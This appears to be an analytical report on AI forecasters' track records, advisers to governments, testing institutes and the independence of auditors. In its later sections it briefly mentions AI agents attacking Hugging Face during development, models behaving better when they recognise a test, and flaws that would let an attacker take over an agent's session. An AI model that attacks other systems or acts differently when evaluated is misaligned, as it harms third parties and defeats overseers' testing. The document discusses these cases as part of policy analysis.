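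The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026. It had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. With three borrowed dollars, each dollar of its own supported four dollars of investments, so a 25% fall in those investments would wipe out its capital. Some of its main holdings fell by about 30%, and its banks demanded more collateral. The fund survived by selling most of its shares in public companies to the investment firm Citadel at a discount of more than 10%, and had about $10 billion left.

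Aschenbrenner's fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). If both figures are right, a dollar invested in January grew to about $5.40 by the end of June, then shrank to about $1.90. Investors' results therefore depended heavily on when they joined. The trading firm Jane Street said its stake was flat for the year but still up overall, Fortune (2026) reported. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reported that by November he was exploring a return to trading with borrowed money.

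These returns are poor evidence about Aschenbrenner's forecasts. Borrowing multiplied both the gains and the losses. Share prices also depend on what other investors already expect, so AI shares could crash in a month when AI progressed exactly as he predicted.

### Why people listened

Aschenbrenner's first backers were people he already knew. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI. The investor Nat Friedman got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. Both helped start the fund, which Aschenbrenner launched at the same time as the essay, so the essay's popularity cannot explain their support, though it may explain why so many others invested later.

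Aschenbrenner's job at OpenAI mattered more to the essay. An AI governance expert told Goldman that he had taken "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and presented it well. Few outsiders could have described that common wisdom so confidently, and readers had reason to believe that a former OpenAI employee knew what its researchers thought. Without him, the same ideas would probably have reached investors and officials later and in a less readable form.

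Kokotajlo had also worked at OpenAI, and had shown his sincerity with his own money. One of his co-authors, Scott Alexander, writes the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, which gave *AI 2027* a large audience from the start. But Alexander's announcement there, *Introducing AI 2027*, opened instead with an essay in which Kokotajlo had predicted the next five years of AI. "He got it all right," Alexander wrote, then qualified the claim with "Okay, not literally all."

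A good forecasting record can serve as a credential because readers can check it without judging the forecaster's latest argument. Kokotajlo's record did not depend on inside access, since he made the predictions in *What 2026 looks like* (2021) while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, before he joined OpenAI.

### How accurate was the 2021 essay?

The table compares some of the essay's main predictions with events, drawing on Alexander's list of errors and the interview with Collier.

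| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By 2023, training a model costs over $100 million and revenue covers it | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion by the end of 2023 | Right |
| By 2025, developers care less about bigger models than about letting models work for longer and in teams | Companies released reasoning models and agents | Right |
| Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026 | They did | Right |
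| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots in 2026 | More than a billion did | Too low |
| The US restricts chip exports to China in 2024 | It did so in 2022 | Wrong year |
| AI masters the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 | Meta's Cicero played it well in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI | Wrong year |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse, and new factories were late | Wrong |
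| Companies train agents on games | They mainly used mathematics, coding and web research | Wrong |
| AI propaganda and censorship help split liberals and conservatives onto separate online platforms by 2026 | No such split occurred | Wrong |

Kokotajlo was best at predicting what developers would try next, and worse on factories and politics. He is not sure how wrong he was about propaganda, because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. He also told Collier that he had predicted no self-driving cars, but that is a doubtful success, since Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities by 2025.

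The essay gave few probabilities, so nobody can score it in the usual way. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which for a single event is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so overconfidence leads to worse scores. Readers of a story have to decide afterwards which details matter and how far off a date can be and still count as correct, and generous readers will find more successes.

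Luck is another possible explanation, and Kokotajlo says he was lucky to get some of the years exactly right. If a detailed scenario had a 3% chance of looking this accurate by luck, and 100 people had written one in 2021, there would be a 95% chance that at least one looked this good. If only five people had written one, the chance would be 14%. Few people seem to have published anything as detailed at the time, so luck alone is a weak explanation. Kokotajlo invited critics to produce an equally detailed and more accurate scenario of their own from 2021.

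### Scoring and revising *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains more numbers, so it is easier to score. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted rise.

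The forecasters graded their own work, and the result depends on how they averaged it. If they had counted each prediction separately instead of grouping similar ones, the mean in February would have been 75%. They published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so others can try a different method. They disclosed that one of their original graphs contained an error. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but slightly faster than in a typical run of their model at the scenario's pace.

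The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times since. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a lab's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The August update made only small changes.

The biggest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A lab would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of reaching this level before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

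Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had multiplied the pace by 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8), which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation would then put AI's contribution anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4.

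The revision also counts against the group's model. In August, the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues openly tried to work out what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a government that had planned around the August forecast would have had to change its plans within three months.

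### Does working at a lab qualify someone to forecast?

One objection to both men is that a year or two at OpenAI doesn't make anyone an expert on politics or economics. Whether China will steal a model and how a president will react depend on institutions that neither man had worked in. Kokotajlo's record partly supports the objection, since his prediction about politics and the internet was among his worst. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun face the same objection, despite their far stronger scientific credentials.

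The same dispute arises over economic growth. Kokotajlo complains that many economists say superintelligence could not make the economy grow by more than 10% a year, just because that has never happened before. He replies that growth has sped up in the past, and that rabbits and grass can reproduce in weeks, so no law of nature rules out much faster growth. Collier answers that people at almost any time in history would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution. Rabbits show that fast growth is physically possible, but an economy also needs factories, power stations and permission to build them. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo underestimated how long chip factories take to build.

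The best reply to the objection is that titles are also a poor guide to accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, and found that a doctorate or more experience made little difference to how accurate they were. If so, an official has good reason to listen to a former lab employee with a public forecasting record over a professor who has never published a testable forecast.

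But a forecaster's record on one kind of question may not predict their accuracy on another. Kokotajlo says the 2021 essay should raise people's confidence in *AI 2027* only somewhat, because the later scenario involves more technological leaps, including AI that improves itself. A record also takes years to build, so a newcomer with a better argument may not have one. And an official who has to decide in 2026 whether to act on a forecast for 2027 cannot wait to see whether it comes true.

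## Who advises governments and tests models for them

Officials often have to act before anyone can tell whether a forecast like *AI 2027* is right, so they rely on people who seem to understand AI. Some of these people talk to legislators for an afternoon, and others take government jobs testing models before release. Governments want advisers who know how frontier labs work but don't depend on them, and few people meet both conditions.

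### Four ways in

| Route | What usually gets someone in | Who pays them | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited testimony | A prominent job or a well-known organisation | Usually their employer | Make an argument and answer questions |
| Political appointment | The trust of a president or minister | The government, if anyone | Write policy and influence decisions |
| Technical civil service | Research or engineering skill | The government | Test models and brief officials |
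| Funded fellowship | A competitive application | A charity or company | Help an office draft questions, memos and bills |

Degrees probably matter most for the civil service and fellowships, where strangers compare applications. A president can appoint almost any adviser he trusts.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators hosted nine private meetings about AI. The four, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, later published an official list of participants. It has 174 entries for 169 people, because five attended twice. The table sorts the entries by the job or organisation given on the list.

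| Sector | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 68 | 39% |
| Advocacy groups and other non-profits | 30 | 17% |
| Think tanks | 23 | 13% |
| Universities | 20 | 11% |
| Unions | 16 | 9% |
| Trade and professional bodies | 11 | 6% |
| Current or former officials, and others | 6 | 3% |

These figures somewhat understate the role of business. Eric Schmidt, for example, once ran Google, but the list gives his position at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Many of the trade bodies also represent companies.

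Fortune (2023) reported a total of 165 guests. The difference comes from the first forum, for which *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 22 participants and the official list has 31. The official list seems to include colleagues who accompanied the main guests. Meta, for instance, has entries for both Mark Zuckerberg and his head of global affairs, Nick Clegg.

The first forum was the least balanced of the well-attended ones. More than 65 senators came. Of the 31 participants, 16 were listed with a current or former company job, not counting Schmidt, and only one, Deborah Raji of Berkeley, was a university researcher. Even one of the chief executives on the list, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, wrote that it might not be "the most representative and inclusive list", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*.

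The mix of guests varied at later forums. Five of the 15 guests at the forum on jobs came from unions. The forum on national security included two civil liberties groups and one union, but most guests were former officials or came from technology companies, defence companies and think tanks.

The actor and director Justine Bateman complained after the second forum that only one of the first 43 witnesses was an artist. The senators later invited a musician and the actors' union. But the full witness list includes only two serving state officials and nobody from a foreign government. It also includes no data annotators or content moderators, and nobody invited because an AI system had wrongly denied them a loan or a job. Civil rights groups and unions had to speak for these people.

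An invitation didn't guarantee much time to speak. At the fourth forum, 16 guests shared two hours, an average of seven and a half minutes each. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity, told Miller she had no chance to return to discrimination in banking. Several people in the room said the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, spoke for a notable amount of time.

At the eighth forum, Schumer asked each guest to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, estimated at least 10%. Stuart Russell noticed that the people who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. That could mean money influences beliefs, but people who think AI is safe are also more likely to invest in it or work for an AI company.

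It is hard to find a law that the forums changed. After the first forum, Schumer said "every single person" had raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI (Senate Democrats). In May 2024, the four senators published a policy roadmap. Miller and Hendrix (2024) reported in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* that some industry leaders praised the roadmap but most others found it disappointing.

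The roadmap's best-known recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and development. A national commission chaired by Schmidt had published that number in 2021, so the senators could have made the same recommendation without holding any forums. More than two years later, Congress still had not passed a law regulating frontier AI.

### David Sacks

David Sacks had a much more direct role in government decisions than most of the forums' guests. He has degrees in economics and law, was an early executive at PayPal, and co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. In June 2024 he hosted a fundraiser for Donald Trump at his home in San Francisco. That December, Trump chose him as the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

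Sacks joined as a special government employee, a status for temporary staff who work no more than 130 days a year. This allowed him to stay at Craft, and the White House gave him ethics waivers to work on policy that might affect his remaining investments. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. A spokesperson for Sacks denied that he had a conflict of interest and said government service had cost him money.

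Sacks was one of three officials who signed the administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025. That December, he championed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Before Trump appointed Sacks, the Republican platform had already promised to repeal President Biden's AI order, so the administration would probably have favoured light regulation without him. Sacks may have had more influence on the campaign against state laws, which divided Republicans.

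Investing taught him how technology companies raise money and which rules they dislike, and it also gave him a stake in the results. The waivers made it legal for him to advise despite that stake, but people who lose from a policy have good reason to distrust an adviser who may profit from it.

### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, pays fellows with expertise in AI and other new technologies to work in government offices and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and for two important congressional committees. Open Philanthropy, which also funded MATS, had helped start Horizon with a grant of nearly $3 million.

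Critics told Politico that this money was shifting Washington's attention from existing harms, such as discrimination, to the risk of human extinction. They also thought that strict licensing, one possible response to that risk, would help the leading labs by keeping out competitors. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, one of those labs. Horizon said that its funders did not choose the fellows or where they worked.

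A funder can have influence without choosing the fellows. If a charity pays for an AI specialist in a congressional office that has none, the office will probably spend more time on AI, and on the questions that specialist considers important. Without the specialist, though, the office might have relied on lobbyists. Politico reported later that year that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund another group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Comparing the bills and questions from offices with and without fellows would reveal more about the funders' influence than the list of donors does.

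### Which scientists international organisations cite

Scientists can also influence policy through their papers. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) studies citations of scientific papers by intergovernmental organisations such as the United Nations and the World Bank. The researchers linked a database of policy documents to one of scientific papers and found 230,737 papers that these organisations had cited between 2015 and 2023.

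Asatani and colleagues divided the credit for each paper equally among its co-authors, then counted how many of the top-ranked authors in each field it took to reach 30% of the field's credit. In climate modelling, it took 258 people, or 0.62% of the cited authors. In data science and AI, it took 3.5%, so influence was much less concentrated. The leading AI authors also rarely wrote papers together, whereas the leading climate modellers formed one tight group.

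Policy documents were much more likely to cite a paper if its authors had been cited in them before. Only 0.71% of all papers since 2015 had been cited directly, but the chance exceeded 10% if any author already had eight or more cited papers. Asatani and colleagues call this a Matthew effect.

The researchers matched 2,450 climate papers by leading authors with papers on very similar subjects by other people, to test whether the leading authors had just studied more relevant subjects. Organisations cited 50.1% of the leading authors' papers and 28.1% of the others. This comparison is partly circular, because the study defined leading authors by how often organisations had cited them. Choosing authors this way would produce a gap even if chance alone determined which papers were cited. A better test would identify leading authors from citations in earlier years and compare only their later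 papers.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of influence. A report may cite a paper as background without basing any recommendation on it. Citations also don't record cases where a lab executive persuades a minister in conversation, and the study acknowledges that it misses such informal exchanges. This gap matters especially in AI, where companies keep some of the most important evidence private.

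### Should NeurIPS speak for AI scientists?

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that the NeurIPS conference tell governments what AI researchers agree on, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate scientists. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, already summarises evidence, but Bommasani sees building consensus as a separate job.

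The IPCC asks governments and organisations to nominate experts, then chooses among them for expertise and a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. The experts discuss the evidence repeatedly instead of voting. If they still disagree, they say so and use fixed terms for likelihood. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the evidence.

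Bommasani suggests three cheap trials for NeurIPS: a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after. They would begin with technical questions that policymakers already face, including which tests of AI models are reliable enough to use in law and whether laws should apply to models above a certain amount of training compute, such as the 10^26 operations in California's SB 53.

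Some AI researchers would object that policy isn't NeurIPS's business, or that they disagree too much to reach a consensus. Bommasani replies that the conference already accepts papers on policy and that climate scientists once disagreed fiercely too. People can also agree on how to measure a risk before they agree on its size.

A more serious objection is that a conference doesn't represent everyone whose knowledge matters. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, but nobody chose them to represent the field, let alone the public. They had to afford the trip and, in many cases, get a visa. Many work for AI companies, and Bommasani acknowledges that the conference relies heavily on industry funding and that industry figures help lead it. A survey of attendees could therefore give companies' views extra weight while appearing to report scientific opinion.

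NeurIPS could choose a balanced panel, as the IPCC does, instead of surveying whoever attends. The panel's findings would then get their authority more from how its members were selected than from the conference's name. On many questions, computer scientists would need help from lawyers, economists and security specialists. A panel considering which tests are reliable would need fewer outsiders than one considering what should happen after a model fails.

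Critics of the IPCC say its reliance on consensus leads it to emphasise outcomes that experts can agree on and play down extreme ones. Experts on AI disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus report on AI might give those risks the least coverage, even though they would do the most harm.

### The British and American testing institutes

Britain and the United States both announced government institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department.

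| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| First leaders' previous jobs | Chair Ian Hogarth was an investor; director Oliver Ilott was a civil servant | Director Elizabeth Kelly was a White House economic adviser |
| Early technical leaders | Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind; Jade Leung, from OpenAI | Paul Christiano, from a research non-profit and earlier OpenAI |
| Nationality rules | Civil service rules, with some flexibility | US citizens, with few exceptions |
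| Pay for technical staff | About £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 advertisements | Federal scales, generally up to just under $200,000 |
| Initial funding | £100 million | $10 million |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with labs | Voluntary agreements with labs |
| Power to block a release | None | None of its own |

Hogarth's appointment shows that leading such a body does not require a doctorate. Before it, he had founded a music start-up, invested in AI companies including Anthropic, and co-written an annual report on the state of AI. In April 2023 he published a widely read essay calling for a slower race to superhuman AI, and two months later the government chose him to lead the taskforce that became the institute. The institute's senior scientists Irving, Leung and Christiano have more conventional credentials, including doctorates.

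Both institutes pay far less than frontier labs offer leading researchers, but unlike a lab, they can offer the chance to test several companies' unreleased models. The British institute started with much more money, which probably helped it recruit early.

Both institutes can have some influence without legal power. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. The government test led to a change in a product people were already using, although other security researchers might have found the flaws later.

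A company has little reason to resist a quick repair, but it might resist an institute that wanted to delay a profitable model for six months, and it could refuse access next time. The American government has stronger tools outside CAISI. A June 2026 executive order asked for voluntary access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto…* (2026). A test result therefore matters more when someone with legal authority is willing to act on it.

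### Moves between labs and government

People move in both directions between AI companies and the bodies that advise on or test their models. Kelly left the American institute in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Christiano went from OpenAI to non-profit research, then to the same institute, and later to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, now runs the company Axiomatic AI. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues for public, standardised tools to test AI systems.

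Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. The committee that reviewed his appointments told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office. Such a rule can temporarily stop former officials from using their old contacts, but it can't stop serving officials from favoring a company that might later offer them a job.

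These moves also have benefits. A researcher who has trained large models knows where a company might hide or overlook a weakness. If governments refused to hire anyone from a lab, they would have to learn much of this from the companies they were testing.

### The shortage of independent auditors

Private auditors could do some of this work instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more information is not enough, because some details must stay confidential and others take an expert to interpret. Accountants solve a similar problem for investors by examining a company's private records and publishing a conclusion.

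Legislators increasingly favor independent checks on AI companies. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, Transformer, 2026) describes an Illinois law, passed in July, that requires auditors to check whether companies keep their own safety promises. California's legislature has passed SB 813, which would certify independent verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). A Massachusetts bill would go further than the Illinois law by requiring annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Legislators were still negotiating its final text in mid-November.

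Irwin found that too few people are qualified to do all this. Auditors have to understand both the models and how a company makes decisions about them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of these skills, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one". Training more people may take longer than legislators expect.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the demand could grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six companies need audits. Each risk evaluation takes ten people eight weeks, and each annual compliance audit takes six people twelve weeks. With three evaluations a year, the work for one company is

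3 × 10 × 8 + 6 × 12 = 312 person-weeks.

Auditing six companies would take 1,872 person-weeks a year, or about 41 full-time auditors working 46 weeks each. If each company had three models that needed separate evaluations, about 103 auditors would be needed. If 200 people have the right skills but 60% of them have recently worked for one of the six companies or own its shares, a strict independence rule would leave 80 auditors, fewer than the 103 needed.

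AI can help with the work, but auditors then have to check the AI. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a small team from METR had to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the team relied on AI models to analyse the transcripts and worried about whether the answers were accurate. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

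### Expertise and independence

METR's investigation also shows how an auditor can depend on the company it is investigating. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, but Stan reports that OpenAI paid for the AI services METR used in the investigation, worth about $400,000. METR also had to ask repeatedly for higher usage limits, which OpenAI raised from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute. The resulting report was thorough, but a less cooperative company could have slowed the work without openly refusing anything.

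Personal ties caused another dispute. One of the lead investigators is married to Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board soon afterwards. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR said he was appointed after the investigation had ended. She also mentions someone who had recently left Anthropic for METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. Labs and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small community, and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models.

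Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. He says the rules don't cover recent jobs at a lab, past consulting or pending job offers, and are too lenient about family and friends. Donors to an evaluator can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator's sister runs the company under review and offers the evaluator a much better-paid job halfway through. Even without a job offer, evaluators may soften a report so that the company will invite them back.

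AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, sets out basic protections. Labs should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. These conditions address ownership and payment much better than they address an evaluator's hope of a future job or invitation.

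The trade-off can be written as

P(public learns of a flaw) = P(evaluator finds it) × P(evaluator reports it, given that it was found).

Suppose a former lab researcher would find 80% of a model's serious flaws and report 70% of those, while an outsider would find 40% and report 95%. The public would learn of 56% of the flaws from the former researcher and 38% from the outsider. But if the former researcher wanted a job at the company and reported only 40% of the flaws they found, the public would learn of only 32% from them, and the outsider would be more useful.

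Using both evaluators is better still. With the original numbers, the public would learn of about 73% of the flaws (1 − 0.44 × 0.62) if the two worked independently. This supports the AI Evaluator Forum's recommendation that each lab use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. The gain would be smaller if the evaluators shared donors or both feared losing access.

Evaluators also need to see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have prevented it. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* adds that they need enough resources and that their findings must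 influence real decisions. Apollo would get more work under such a system, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument about timing.

Anthropic promised evaluators this kind of access in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. The access is voluntary, so critics have no way to make OpenAI keep that promise.

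### What Congress might change

A federal law could give evaluators a right to access that companies now grant by choice. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had proposed three major bills by early December 2026, and two House members were preparing a fourth.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits of the largest developers' safety practices | Introduced in the House, later revised |
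| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposed in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |
| Jacobs and Beyer's bill | Independent verifiers, with the government doing some of the work at first | No text by mid-November |

The first three would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. An evaluator who found a serious problem could then take it to someone with the power to act, instead of hoping the company would listen. All three would also leave stronger state laws in place.

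The bills would not increase the number of qualified people, though. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would come from the same small group that labs, METR and CAISI already compete for. Most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months, which would give the government some time to recruit and train staff. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer want a transition period for the same reason.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Irwin thought the FRONTIER Act was unlikely to pass in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. After that, sponsors would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.
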